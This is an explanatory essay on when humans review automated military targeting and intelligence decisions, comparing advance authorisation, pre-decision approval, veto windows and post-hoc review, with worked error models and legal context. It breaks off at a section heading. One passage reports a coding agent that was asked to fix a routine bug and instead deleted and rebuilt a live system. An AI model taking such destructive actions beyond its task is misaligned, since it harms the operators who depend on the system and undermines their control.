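# Human Review Before and After Automated Military and Intelligence Decisions

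## What it means to review an automated decision before or after it takes effect

Armed forces and intelligence services use software to pick out possible targets, to rank suspects and, in some weapons, to fire. In human review, a person examines what such a system has proposed or done. Pre-decision review requires a person to examine one output and approve it before it takes effect. In post-hoc review, a person examines a decision after it has taken effect, for example after a missile has landed or an agency has begun reading someone's messages.

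Two other arrangements are the veto window and advance authorisation. A veto window gives a person a limited time to stop an action that otherwise goes ahead. In advance authorisation, a commander approves a whole class of actions within limits on target type, area and time, so nobody approves each one. Governments, lawyers and engineers disagree about which of these arrangements leaves people with enough control.

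### From finding a target to assessing the strike

Targeting is the military term for the work that leads up to an attack. In its simplest form, someone finds an object or person of possible interest and identifies what or who it is. Staff then nominate the target, meaning they propose it for attack, and a commander approves or refuses. If the commander approves, a crew or weapon strikes, and analysts assess the effects.

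NATO divides these steps into six phases. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) reconstructs them from alliance doctrine and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners. Before the cycle begins, the alliance's political council approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots. The force commander turns that guidance into objectives. In the second phase, staff study how the enemy's systems work together and check that the intelligence on each target is correct and that an attack would serve the objectives and be lawful. They then nominate the target for a joint list and rank it. Planners next match targets to weapons and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. The commander gives final approval, units plan and fly the mission, and the cycle ends with an assessment of the results. Studying a single target system, such as an oil refinery, can take months.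 When a rocket launcher appears unexpectedly, there is no time for such study, and the same steps may have to fit into minutes.

Most of this work now uses software, though to varying degrees. Some of the software is old and simple. Ekelhof mentions one program that calculates how many weapons of a given type a target requires and another that estimates damage to the surroundings. Newer systems learn patterns from large volumes of data, which can include satellite imagery, communications, biometric records and audio signals, according to Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) judged the use of AI for setting overall goals to be more an aspiration than a reality. They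 placed its current and near-future uses in later steps, such as nominating and ranking targets, tracking them, choosing munitions and assessing damage afterwards.

*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that the Pentagon made Maven Smart System a formal programme of record in March 2026. This gives the software, which is used for intelligence and targeting, a settled place in military plans and budgets. Automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine, but a mission in which one small piloted drone hits one target still typically involves three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage.

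Intelligence work follows steps roughly parallel to those of targeting. An agency collects communications, images or travel records, selects the small part that anyone will look at, and flags messages or people that deserve attention. Somebody then acts on the flag by opening a file, starting surveillance or passing a name to another service. Selecting and flagging are the natural jobs for software, because no staff could read everything the agency collects. Intelligence work and targeting also overlap. According to Ekelhof, intelligence personnel perform roughly 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. An intelligence flag can also become a target nomination, as with the software Blanchard and Bruun describe, which can mark someone as a potential target because data on his daily habits resemble the data on people already under suspicion.

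Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it identifies a target and applies force to it without further human input. A decision-support system recommends a target or an action to a person and does not itself release a weapon. As Blanchard and Bruun note, an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

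Whether a human reviews a decision before or after it takes effect can depend on a setting. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. The radar, missile and software are the same in both modes.

### Four positions on one timeline

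Engineers had a vocabulary for such settings long before the current debate about military AI. In 2000 the psychologists and engineers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out a ten-level scale of automation, reproduced in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings 2014). At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers the person a full set of options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 one. At level 5, the first at which the computer can carry out its own suggestion, it "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution", and at level 7 it "executes automatically, then necessarily informs humans". At level 8 it informs them only if they ask, at level 9 only if it decides to, and at level 10 it acts without regard to them.

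Military writers more often speak of a loop. A human *in* the loop must approve each action, a human *on* the loop can interrupt it, and a human *out* of the loop can do neither. These terms correspond roughly to the four positions of review, as follows.

| Position | When the person acts | What follows if the person does nothing | Level of automation | Loop term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance authorisation | Before the system has met any particular target | Without the authorisation, no mission; once it is given, the system acts within the limits | 7 to 10, or 6 if someone also supervises | Out, or on if someone supervises |
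| Pre-decision review | After the nomination, before the strike | No strike | 5, or 3 to 4 if people also carry out the strike | In |
| Veto window | After the nomination, before the strike | The strike goes ahead | 6 | On |
| Post-hoc review | After the strike | The strike has already happened | 7, or 8 if someone asks | Out, as regards that strike |

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the step from 5 to 6 is a change in kind, although the numbering makes it look as small as any other. A process that requires approval has no effect without it, whereas a process subject to a veto runs to completion unless a person intervenes. If that person is asleep, overloaded or cut off, a weapon that needs approval does not fire, but one that is only subject to a veto does.

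Whether a review is pre-decision or post-hoc depends on whether it happens before or after the decision takes effect, not on how quickly it happens. A person who must sign off a batch of nominations at the end of each week performs pre-decision review, because none of the nominations takes effect before the sign-off. Someone who looks at a strike ten seconds after impact is performing post-hoc review.

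Baum and Laux use "on the loop" more broadly than is common in the military. They apply it to a person who reads the logs every week and adjusts the system, and to a person who sets its limits beforehand, because both can correct the process as a whole. They add that neither can alter an individual decision when the system makes it. For anyone asking who could have stopped a particular strike, the narrower military sense is safer.

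Level 7 also falls short of post-hoc review, strictly speaking, because the machine informs people but somebody still has to examine what it reports. At levels 9 and 10, there may be nothing to examine.

### One vehicle in each position

An invented case shows what each position means for the reviewer. A drone is circling over farmland behind a front line. At 3.12 a.m. its software labels a lorry carrying long tubes as a rocket launcher, with a confidence score of 87 per cent. The tubes could be rockets or irrigation pipes.

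Under advance authorisation, a commander made the human decision the evening before. She had several hours to study a map, the intelligence on an enemy rocket battery and a description of what the software treats as a launcher, perhaps with its test results. She could have shrunk the area, shortened the period, excluded the roads around a village or kept the drone on the ground. She never saw this lorry. At 3.12 the drone, which in this version is an autonomous weapon, matches the lorry to the type she approved and attacks it. Nobody can intervene now unless there is a radio link and somebody is watching. Blanchard and Bruun describe this as a generalised human decision, made in advance, which the weapon turns into a particular one during the attack. Ekelhof gives a milder example that has existed in aircraft for years. The crew flicks a "consent" switch at the start of a mission, and the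 aircraft then releases flares and other countermeasures by itself whenever its sensors detect a threat.

Under pre-decision review, an analyst sees the image of the lorry, the label, the score and the location, and perhaps the lorry's route over the past hour. The system does not act until she approves. She can enlarge the picture, ask for another pass by the drone, consult a colleague or refuse. Her screen shows no countdown, but she knows the lorry may reach the trees in four minutes and will get away if she has not approved by then.

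With a veto window, she has the same picture and a countdown of, say, thirty seconds in which she can cancel the attack or let it proceed. Asking for another pass is little use unless she cancels first. If she is on the telephone or the link drops, the attack proceeds. The countdown may also start after hours in which nothing happened, and Cummings notes that people find it very hard to sustain focused attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes.

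The officer doing the post-hoc review opens a file at nine o'clock the next morning. He has the drone's recording, the log with the score and film of the explosion, and he may have weeks to study them. If someone can get to the field, he may also have evidence that nobody had at 3.12, such as pieces of plastic pipe. Ekelhof points out that harm to civilians in an air campaign may stay invisible until somebody assesses it on the ground. The officer can correct the record and recommend that the army stop using the software near farms, but he can't reverse the strike. If the flag had only led to a tap on the driver's phone, he could have ended the tap, though not undone the hours of listening that had already taken place.

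So the person with the most evidence has the least power over what happens to the lorry, and the commander, who has the widest power, decides without any evidence about it. A force can use more than one of the four, so the same strike can have a commander who set the limits, an operator with a veto and an officer who reads the file in the morning.

### What an approval approves

Pre-decision review looks the most like an ordinary human decision, because the attack required the analyst's approval. But she could only approve or reject the one lorry the software had already chosen. If two hundred vehicles crossed the drone's field of view that night, she did not compare them. If the software missed a real launcher under a tarpaulin, she had no opportunity to nominate it or even to know it was there.

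The scale of automation can describe this situation if each stage of a system is rated separately. Cummings explains that Parasuraman and his colleagues applied the levels this way to the stages of handling information, from taking it in to acting on it. In the lorry's case, the attack might be at level 5 and the sorting that came before it at level 7 or higher, but "human in the loop" describes only the attack.

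Baum and Laux reach a similar conclusion by arguing that whether a person is in or on the loop depends on the process being considered. In their example, a car asks the driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene. The driver is therefore in the loop for lane changes, on it for the route and out of it for emergency braking. The analyst, likewise, is in the loop for the attack on the lorry but out of it for the selection of what appears on her screen. Whoever decided that the software should display only vehicles scoring above 80 per cent gave a kind of advance authorisation, possibly without thinking of it as a military decision. If nobody can revise that threshold once the system is in use, Baum and Laux would class the choice as design rather than human involvement in the running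 system.

They also ask whether a reviewer forms her judgement independently of the machine or through its output. An analyst who studies the bare image before seeing the machine's label can disagree with the label on her own grounds. If she sees only a red box labelled "launcher", she has much less basis for disagreeing, even without automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For related reasons, Nadibaidze and colleagues object to the word "support" in "decision-support system". It presupposes that the software strengthens the human role, but in many cases using the software appears to diminish it.

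At the extreme, the approval becomes a formality. The action still cannot happen without a signature, but Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) argue in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that an approval step people pass routinely provides no oversight at all. Knowing only that approval was required therefore reveals very little about how carefully anyone reviewed the decision.

Courts outside the military field have also had to determine which step counts as the decision. In its *SCHUFA* judgment on European data protection law, which Baum and Laux cite, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision, even though the score is only an input to someone else's choice. The ruling does not govern targeting, but it shows that a legal system can treat an automated score as the decision, rather than the human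 approval that follows it.

CSIS wants a comparable shift in military policy. The American definition of an autonomous weapon depends on whether a system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and CSIS argues that software which picks targets and directs drones to them should itself count as a weapon system. This change would cover a program that commands a swarm by itself. It is less clear that it would cover the case of the lorry, because the proposed wording still requires that no human intervenes, and the analyst does. Yet CSIS also concludes that the rules would cover any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is a much wider claim than its proposed definition supports.

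"Out of the loop" can mislead in the opposite direction, by suggesting less human control than there is. Nobody may be able to recall a weapon after launch, but staff may have studied its target, such as a depot, for months, and a commander may have approved the attack after hearing legal and political advisers. Ekelhof argues from such cases that people exercise control throughout the targeting process, and that a debate about the moment of firing overlooks most of that control. Her argument is persuasive for planned attacks on fixed targets but weaker for the lorry, which was on nobody's list. She expressly leaves self-defence out of her analysis because no elaborate process precedes it. The argument also depends on people doing the earlier work. If software finds the depot, checks the intelligence and ranks the result, months of process may contain little human judgement, and Ekelhof warns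 that careless use of such technology could bring an unacceptable loss of control.

### Reviewing a case and auditing a system

Post-hoc review, in the sense used so far, concerns a single decision. Reviewers might check whether a lorry that the software marked as a launcher was one and, if it was not, whether anyone should have known. In an audit of the system's performance, auditors would instead count how many of all the vehicles marked as launchers in March were launchers, and how many launchers the software missed.

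Investigating a single strike and auditing the software require different evidence. Even a complete set of strike files could not show how often the software fails, because it would leave out the nominations that analysts rejected and the vehicles that the software never marked. An audit might find that 95 labels in 100 were correct without showing whether the lorry was among the other five. An army that did only one kind of review could audit its software every month without establishing what happened in the field at 3.12, or investigate that strike carefully and go on using software that makes the same mistake every week.

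Reviewers can believe they are correcting individual decisions when their comments are only used to change the system later. Faas and colleagues spent three months with eight tutors on a university statistics course who read logs of conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. The tutors examined conversations one at a time, at least five a week, and commented on the assistant's behaviour. Their comments did not help the student in the log. The lecturer used all the comments together, in a single update to the model. The tutors remained unsure whether their work had any effect, even after the screen was redesigned. The researchers attribute this to the tutors having no way to trace a comment to a change in the system or to the people the change affected. A study of eight tutors with little at stake cannot predict how officers behave, but the cause it identifies is not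 specific to statistics courses.

In NATO's cycle, the results of the final phase feed back into the first, where commanders adjust their goals and tasks. A finding about one lorry protects the next one only if somebody at that stage narrows the authorised area, raises the threshold or withdraws the software.

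## Why the timing of review changes how much humans control

An army gives up some control when it stops having an analyst approve each strike and instead has an officer read the files the next morning. How much it gives up depends on what the software decides, how soon someone reads the files, and how much control the analyst's approval provided. The argument that review after the fact weakens control rests on several separate mechanisms. Some matter mainly when the decision kills someone, while others apply equally to a flag that starts surveillance.

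### What a late review can no longer do

The plainest reason timing matters is that some decisions can't be reversed. The officer may establish beyond doubt at nine o'clock that the lorry carried irrigation pipes, but the driver is still dead. Software companies can live with late review because they can repair most of their mistakes. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that had a routine bug to fix in December 2025 and instead deleted and rebuilt the live system. Service was restored after 13 hours. They also warn that governance which learns from experience in deployment is a problem wherever the loss may be permanent. Their subject is AI systems that escape control, but the warning applies at least as well to air strikes.

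Surveillance can be partly undone. An agency can stop reading the wrong man's messages and delete its copies, but it may not be able to take back a name it has already passed to another service.

Late review also changes the effect of doing nothing. If a strike needs approval first, it doesn't happen when the analyst is absent or unsure. An analyst with doubts can withhold approval without proving anything. Once the strike has happened, somebody has to produce evidence that it was wrong. An army with too few analysts to approve strikes hits fewer targets, and commanders notice within hours. If it has too few people to review strikes afterwards, strikes continue at the same rate and unread files accumulate.

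A tired analyst may misjudge one lorry and her colleague may get the next one right, but software that confuses pipes with rockets is likely to do so whenever similar pipes appear, in every drone that runs it, until someone finds the error. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, examined the potential for catastrophic accidents of this sort. In a passage that Gizmodo Australia quotes, Scharre imagines a weapon that keeps attacking the wrong targets "until it exhausts its magazine", while others of the same type fail at the same time.

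Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, describes a hypothetical case that unfolds more slowly. Autonomous drones kill several civilians during a one-month operation because their software misreads a local clothing pattern when the camera sees it from a particular angle. Testers had tried the drones on typical regional dress and found no problems. Several platoons have such incidents, but each commander sees too few to suspect a pattern and may dismiss them as accidents, so the drones stay in use for the whole month.

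### What the reviewer gets to see

The officer who reads the file depends on records the system made. If the software saved only the frame in which the lorry's score passed the threshold, he can't study the earlier minutes of footage in which the tubes looked more like pipes.

More capable software can make this worse. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic 2026) considers agents built on large language models that merge data from many sensors. In one example, a radar measures a vehicle's speed at 45 miles an hour and a visual tracker measures 38. The agent infers that both instruments are probably tracking the same vehicle and reports one. This usually helps the operator, but if there were two vehicles, one is now missing from the operator's picture, and from the file too unless the system kept both readings.

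An analyst who reviews the output before the strike sees the same merged picture as the officer who reviews it afterward, so reviewing earlier doesn't solve the problem. But the scene still exists, so she can ask for another drone pass, whereas the officer can no longer get another look at the scene as it was at 3.12.

Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, wants operators, commanders and legal advisers to document their decisions in a form that supports independent review, not just internal record keeping. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) adds that staff should be able to see which model, version, data and rules produced an output. These proposals would help the officer, but they can't recover information the sensors failed to capture.

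A reviewer who works after the decision also needs a reason to open the file. Under pre-decision review, somebody checks every nomination, whether or not anyone complains. Post-hoc review often begins with a complaint, a news report or a visit to the site. If a lorry mislabelled as a rocket launcher burns in a remote field and nobody disputes the label, the army's records show one destroyed rocket launcher. People under secret surveillance are even less able to prompt a review, since they can't complain about something they don't know is happening. Militaries already miss many civilian deaths in their own counts. The cases that do come to light are probably unrepresentative, since a strike on a school is more likely to attract investigators than a strike on a lone driver. An army that learns only from reported cases may correct the faults that embarrass it while others continue to kill people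 unnoticed.

### Who answers for the strike, and who can refuse it

When an analyst approves a strike, it is at least clear who made the decision. In the version with no approval, a commander authorised a class of targets the evening before and never saw this lorry. An engineer trained the software to recognise launchers, and somebody else chose the 80 per cent threshold. Each can truthfully say that the strike also depended on somebody else's choice. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which nobody had the knowledge and control that blame ordinarily requires.

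Some writers deny that the gap exists. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a chain of responsibility is always present, and people shouldn't obscure it by pretending that no human decided anything. Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that everyone in the chain is accountable, though to different degrees. Armed forces already distinguish between mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing. They could apply the same distinctions to an engineer who ignored a known fault, or to a procurement officer who bought a system without proper checks.

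This shows that a military could assign responsibility, but not that there will be any to assign in the hard cases. In the drone example, Kwik concludes that the commanders, operators and legal reviewers all acted reasonably given what they knew. Under Santoro's scheme, each of them made an honest mistake. But post-hoc review can change that for future decisions. As Kwik points out, once reports have established that the drones misidentify local people, a commander who keeps using them as before is no longer making an honest mistake.

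The opposite failure can also occur, with blame landing on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an outcome they had limited control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact to protect the driver. According to a summary published by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the moral version protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

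This description would fit an operator with a thirty-second veto who was on the telephone when the countdown ended, or an analyst who had to approve hundreds of red boxes a day. Requiring the analyst's approval gives an inquiry someone to blame, but she is the wrong person if those who set the pace and designed the screen had more influence on the outcome. Elish's cases show that blame can shift in this way, but they can't show how often it does.

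The last mechanism works more slowly, by changing what staff are able and allowed to do. Baum and Laux draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 account of the "ironies of automation". Automation can leave people with the hardest part of a job while taking away the practice that made them good at it. An analyst who judges lorries every night keeps learning what they look like from above. If she moves to an office that examines two disputed strikes a month, she will probably lose some of that skill, which the army may later need when deciding where the drone may hunt for targets.

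Human approval may also weaken over time without anyone deciding to abolish it. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in AI security, intelligence and related fields. They report that as AI agents prove useful, operators check the outputs less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and gradually hand over authority they never intended to give. This is expert opinion about AI agents in general, and they did not measure the effect in targeting cells.

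Abolishing approval before a strike also removes a person's chance to refuse it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts the possibility that an operator refuses an unethical order among the traditional limits on weapons. An analyst who had to approve a strike could stop it by withholding approval. An officer who reviews strikes afterwards may be appalled by what he reads, but the next strike doesn't require his consent. To stop it, he has to persuade his superiors to restrict or withdraw a system that they have paid for and come to rely on.

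### A model of the two kinds of review

A small amount of algebra separates the mechanisms that always count against post-hoc review from those that depend on circumstances. Suppose that software makes N decisions, that a share e of them are wrong, and that each wrong decision does an amount of harm h. Reviewers who check the decisions beforehand catch a share d of the errors. The harm that remains is

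N · e · (1 − d) · h

Now suppose that people review the decisions only afterwards. They find a share q of the errors, and for each one they find, they can undo a share r of the harm. What remains is

N · e · (1 − q · r) · h

Later review therefore does better than the prior check only if q · r is greater than d. For a killing, r is zero, so the second expression becomes N · e · h whatever the value of q. Any prior check that catches some errors then does better than even a perfect investigation of every strike, which leaves as much harm from those strikes as no investigation.

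Surveillance is different because correcting an error can undo some of the harm. Suppose software selects 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and prompt correction undoes 80 per cent of the harm (r = 0.8, an invented figure). A prior check that catches 60 per cent of the errors leaves the equivalent of 40 full harms. A later review that finds the same 60 per cent leaves 52, made up of 40 from the errors it misses and 12 from harm that correction cannot undo. The later review matches the prior check if it finds 75 per cent of the errors, and leaves only 20 full harms if it finds them all. For surveillance, a thorough later review can therefore beat a moderately good prior check, provided that somebody finds the errors, which secrecy makes hard.

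The value of r isn't fixed either. It falls each week that an agency keeps reading the messages, and it falls sharply if another service arrests the person in the meantime. When review comes after the decision, delay leaves more time for both to happen.

### Thirty days of nominations

These formulas leave out the main benefit of post-hoc review, which is that people can learn from it and make fewer errors later. To account for this learning, suppose that software nominates 100 targets a day, ten of them wrong, and the army strikes every target that nobody rejects. With no check, 300 wrongful strikes take place in 30 days. A nominal check that catches 10 per cent of the errors reduces the total to 270, and a strong check that catches 60 per cent reduces it to 120.

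Suppose next that the army has no check before strikes but completes a review on day 30, and that the resulting changes cut wrongful strikes from ten a day to five. The table shows the running total of wrongful strikes under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Day 30 | Day 38 | Day 60 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check, no review | 300 | 380 | 600 | 900 |
| Nominal check (10%) | 270 | 342 | 540 | 810 |
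| Review on day 30 only | 300 | 340 | 450 | 600 |
| Strong check (60%) | 120 | 152 | 240 | 360 |
| Strong check and review on day 30 | 120 | 136 | 180 | 240 |

From around day 38, the total number of errors is lower with the review than with the nominal check. It is never lower than with the strong check, because the review still leaves five errors a day while the strong check lets through four, so the gap grows by one every day.

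If a prior check cuts the error rate by a share d and a later review on day T cuts it by a share c, their running totals of errors become equal on day T · c ÷ (c − d). If c is no bigger than d, the review never catches up. A review that cut errors by 80 per cent would catch up with the strong check only on day 120, after 480 wrongful strikes under either arrangement. Moving the original review from day 30 to day 7 would bring it level with the nominal check during day 9, but never with the strong one.

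The example assumes that the number of nominations and the error rate stay constant. It also assumes that the strong check works as well on day 90 as on day 1, which favours that check and which experiments on human reviewers give reasons to doubt. Both prior checks benefit from the assumptions that analysts never reject a correct nomination and that their work doesn't slow anything down. Other assumptions favour the review: it finds the cause, and the repair takes effect at once and introduces no new faults. The example also assumes that nobody learns from the rejections. In practice, analysts who turn down six wrong nominations a day might notice within a week that many of them are lorries carrying pipes.

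Finally, the arithmetic counts only wrongful strikes. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, notes that some critics think it improper to delegate lethal judgement to a machine, however few mistakes it makes. The table leaves out this objection, which is their main one.

### Attacks too fast for approval

The most common defence of acting without approval is speed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an autonomous military system may act where communications have failed, and faster than a commander can intervene. If a missile travelling at a kilometre a second appears 20 kilometres from a ship, the crew has 20 seconds to detect, identify and hit it. Competition adds to the pressure to automate. In June 2017, NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, published a warning that adversaries might automate their targeting more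 completely to gain an advantage. *Meaningful Human Command* calls it paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then restrict their autonomy to satisfy a demand for human control.

This defence is convincing for the missile, because waiting for approval may mean losing the ship, and the commander can limit the system beforehand to fast objects on a threatening course. It is much less convincing for the lorry, which would take four minutes to reach the trees, and hardly convincing at all for a building that has been on a target list for weeks. An army can't justify automatic attacks on the building by citing the missile, because the building doesn't require such a fast decision.

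Speed also lets an error repeat more times before review catches it. Marijan observes that mistakes can spread faster when targeting decisions are faster. At 1,000 nominations a day instead of 100, the unchecked army in the example would carry out 3,000 wrongful strikes before it received the results of its first review.

Delay also does harm, which the table set at zero. Suppose that checking makes the army lose a share f of its correct nominations, because analysts wrongly reject them or the target escapes, and that each loss does an amount of harm m. A prior check then does more good than harm only if e · d · h is greater than (1 − e) · f · m. In the example, the strong check prevents six wrongful strikes a day. If it also loses a tenth of the 90 correct targets, the army misses nine real threats a day, so the check is worth having if a wrongful strike is more than one and a half times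 as bad as a missed threat. Most people would say that killing a farmer's family is that much worse than failing to destroy one more lorry, but the comparison may well go the other way when a missed threat could sink a ship with 200 sailors aboard.

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a proposal from an American policy group, would set a minimum time for human decisions. Operational commanders could waive it, and it would not apply to defensive systems that have to react at once. ARI argues that without at least a few seconds to think, an operator can end up approving whatever the system recommends. The defensive exemption is sensible, but a few seconds is a very low minimum for everything else, because an operator who has just noticed an alert probably could not tell a pipe from a rocket in that time.

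### Whether the moment of attack is the wrong moment to judge

Santoro criticises pre-decision review as slow, but his deeper objection is that people are least reliable as a safeguard when the stakes are highest, because time is short, information is poor and the result is irreversible. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers now see one. The van's colour alone means little, so they have to judge by its movements, its timing and how close it comes to known threats.

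He argues that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier's judgement, engineers can in principle build them into the software. If they are not, the soldier is relying on an intuition shaped by stress and fatigue. The novelty of combat doesn't change this, he says, because a situation too strange for a model trained on extensive data will also be too strange for one exhausted operator. He concludes that commanders and designers should settle the balance between missed threats and civilian harm in advance, and that operators should watch for signs that the whole system is drifting rather than intervene in individual decisions.

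He is right that whoever is on shift at 3.12 should not decide how many civilian deaths a force will risk to avoid missing a launcher. That decision belongs to people who have time to think and who answer for the policy. But setting that ratio does not establish whether the lorry is carrying a launcher.

The dilemma also leaves out cues that are systematic but missing from the software because nobody thought to include them. For example, an analyst who grew up on a farm may know that people move pipes at night in the dry season. Santoro limits his claim to an operator who has no more information than the system and is under extreme time pressure. His claim doesn't cover the analyst who has four minutes, a telephone and a drone she can send round again.

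His alternative also has a weakness. Watching for drift is a form of post-hoc review, because the drift consists of wrongful strikes that have already happened. In Kwik's drone case, no single platoon could see the pattern, so a monitor placed with any one of them would have seen only a few unexplained deaths.

A US Army War College Press (2026) monograph on lethal autonomous weapons similarly urges the Pentagon to define human judgement across the whole engagement, rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. This advice is reasonable as long as people exercise judgement in the earlier stages, but Davidovic doubts that they will. The agents she describes decide which sensor to consult next, which conflicting report to rely on and when they have enough data to recommend a target, so people may supervise every stage and still have little effect on the result. She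 thinks some of these agents have no justifiable lethal use under current or foreseeable conditions, although she says it is unclear how far armed forces have got in fielding them.

### Evidence that only exists afterwards

People who review a decision afterwards often know more than those who review it beforehand, especially once they can compare reports from several units. Kwik's strongest point is that some faults can be found only through use. In his drone case, people's knowledge of the software had changed since the tests, although the software and the environment had not. He calls this an "epistemic transformation". A rule that requires new testing only when someone modifies the weapon would not have required it here.

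Reviewing drone strikes afterwards is useful, but humans should still review them beforehand, because the two reviews require different knowledge. If a drone mistakes a farmer for a target because the textile he is wearing confuses it from a certain angle, an engineer has to discover that cause to fix the drone. An analyst reviewing the strike beforehand can save him without knowing the cause, since they only have to look at the picture and see that he is a farmer.

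### An approval that stops nothing

The most serious objection to pre-decision review is that approval may already be a formality. Faas and colleagues, and Baum and Laux, argue that routine approval is not oversight. The example partly supports them. The nominal check lets through 270 of 300 errors, and a competent review overtakes it eight days after reporting. A government that has to choose between an analyst who approves everything and a serious monthly investigation should choose the investigation.

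Kwik's other hypothetical case shows how human review can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. Officers use a chat program, built on a large language model, to analyse targets. Under pressure, they phrase their questions urgently, and the program favours speed over accuracy in response. A month later, a non-governmental organisation reveals that many approved targets were civilian. People had approved them, but the pressure that distorted the program's answers had also discouraged the officers from verifying earlier strikes. Kwik cites press reports of a similar pattern in Israel's use of its Lavender system in Gaza.

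A nominal check that catches only 10 per cent of errors may be even worse than that figure suggests. Leaders who believe that analysts catch most errors have less reason to pay for a review, and an analyst can be blamed if something goes wrong. An army could improve the check instead of removing it, by giving analysts fewer cases, more time and the unlabelled image. It could also make outputs easier to refuse. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* recommends systems in which staff can reject an output without disrupting the workflow, and in which ambiguous cases go automatically to a more senior level. Before spending money on any of this, commanders would want to know whether their check catches 10 per cent of errors or 60, which approval records don't show.

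### Sampled audits, field reports and authorisations that expire

A sampled audit can find errors that nobody reports, because auditors choose decisions at random instead of waiting for complaints. They examine each decision far more thoroughly than a working analyst could. If they include nominations that analysts rejected, they can also estimate how many errors the analysts catch.

If auditors examine five of the 100 daily nominations in the example, they will have checked 35 after a week, with about a 97 per cent chance of having met at least one error. After 30 days they will have checked 150 and can estimate the error rate to within a range of roughly 5 to 15 per cent. They will often miss rare faults. A fault that affects one nomination in 1,000 has only about a 14 per cent chance of appearing in those 150. These figures assume that the auditors recognise an error when they see it,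 which is optimistic in a war zone.

Auditors can check nominated targets before a strike as well as after it. An army could hold back five nominations a day until the auditors have finished with them. Those five would receive a high-quality review before the decision, and the army would learn its error rate partly from people it had not yet attacked. This works for buildings but poorly for lorries, which can move before the audit is finished.

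The tutors whom Faas and colleagues followed were doing something close to a sampled audit. When the researchers redesigned the tutors' screen, they added a filter that let the tutors concentrate on conversations of their choice, and the work became more stimulating. Reviewing cases chosen for their interest is a good way to find strange failures, but it can't show how often the system fails, so an auditor would want to review a random sample as well.

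Kwik proposes a fuller design called iterative assessment. Legal reviewers treat their approval of a system as provisional and revise it as data arrive from the field. They collect those data actively instead of waiting for complaints. The systems log every input and output, like a flight recorder. A formal legal review would probably take longer than the month in which his two cases unfold, so units also share reports directly with one another and with their superiors so that commanders can react within days.

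Once the platoons have compared notes, one commander might stop using the drone. Another might fly extra surveillance and use it only where no local civilians are present, and a third might keep it for defence in places without civilians. All three responses are reasonable. It would be unreasonable to use the drone whenever nobody in view is wearing distinctive clothing, because the clothing is still only a guess about the cause. Until the cause is known, the restriction has to cover the broadest plausible explanation.

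In the example, iterative assessment would move the review earlier and might make its corrections larger. Kwik concedes that iterative assessment can't prevent the first failures, assumes good faith, and takes time, staff and surveillance aircraft away from other work. The example illustrates the first of these limits. Even if reports halved the error rate after only three days, there would be 165 wrongful strikes by day 30, compared with 120 under the strong check.

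Advance authorisation can connect what reviewers learn afterwards to what the system may do next. Baum and Laux observe that reviewers of individual cases judge whether a decision was acceptable, whereas people giving advance authorisation judge whether the limits on the system are tight enough. An audit provides evidence about those limits. If the sample contains too many lorries with pipes, the commander can exclude farm roads from the next authorisation. Baum and Laux also recommend layers of oversight by different people, with some watching individual decisions, some looking for patterns and others checking compliance with the rules. Someone outside the process should judge it, because an analyst who approves strikes is too involved to judge it well.

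A commander could make the connection stricter by letting each authorisation expire, for example after 24 hours, and allowing nobody to renew it before reading the audit of the previous day's strikes. If the auditors were late or overwhelmed, the drones would then stay on the ground by default, as they would if an analyst had withheld approval. With 20 strikes in the daily sample and an error rate of 10 per cent, the sample would have about an 88 per cent chance of including at least one error each day. For the driver on the first night, the only protection would still be the limits the commander had set before the drone took off.

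## What the law of war requires before and after an attack

The law of war places duties on states and people before and after an attack, but it has no article about human review of automated decisions. Governments disagree about whether a commander can fulfil the duties that apply before an attack without anyone looking at each target. Most of the relevant wording comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Turkey never joined it, but lawyers generally treat its main rules on attacks as customary law, which binds states whether or not they joined the treaty.

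### Duties before an attack

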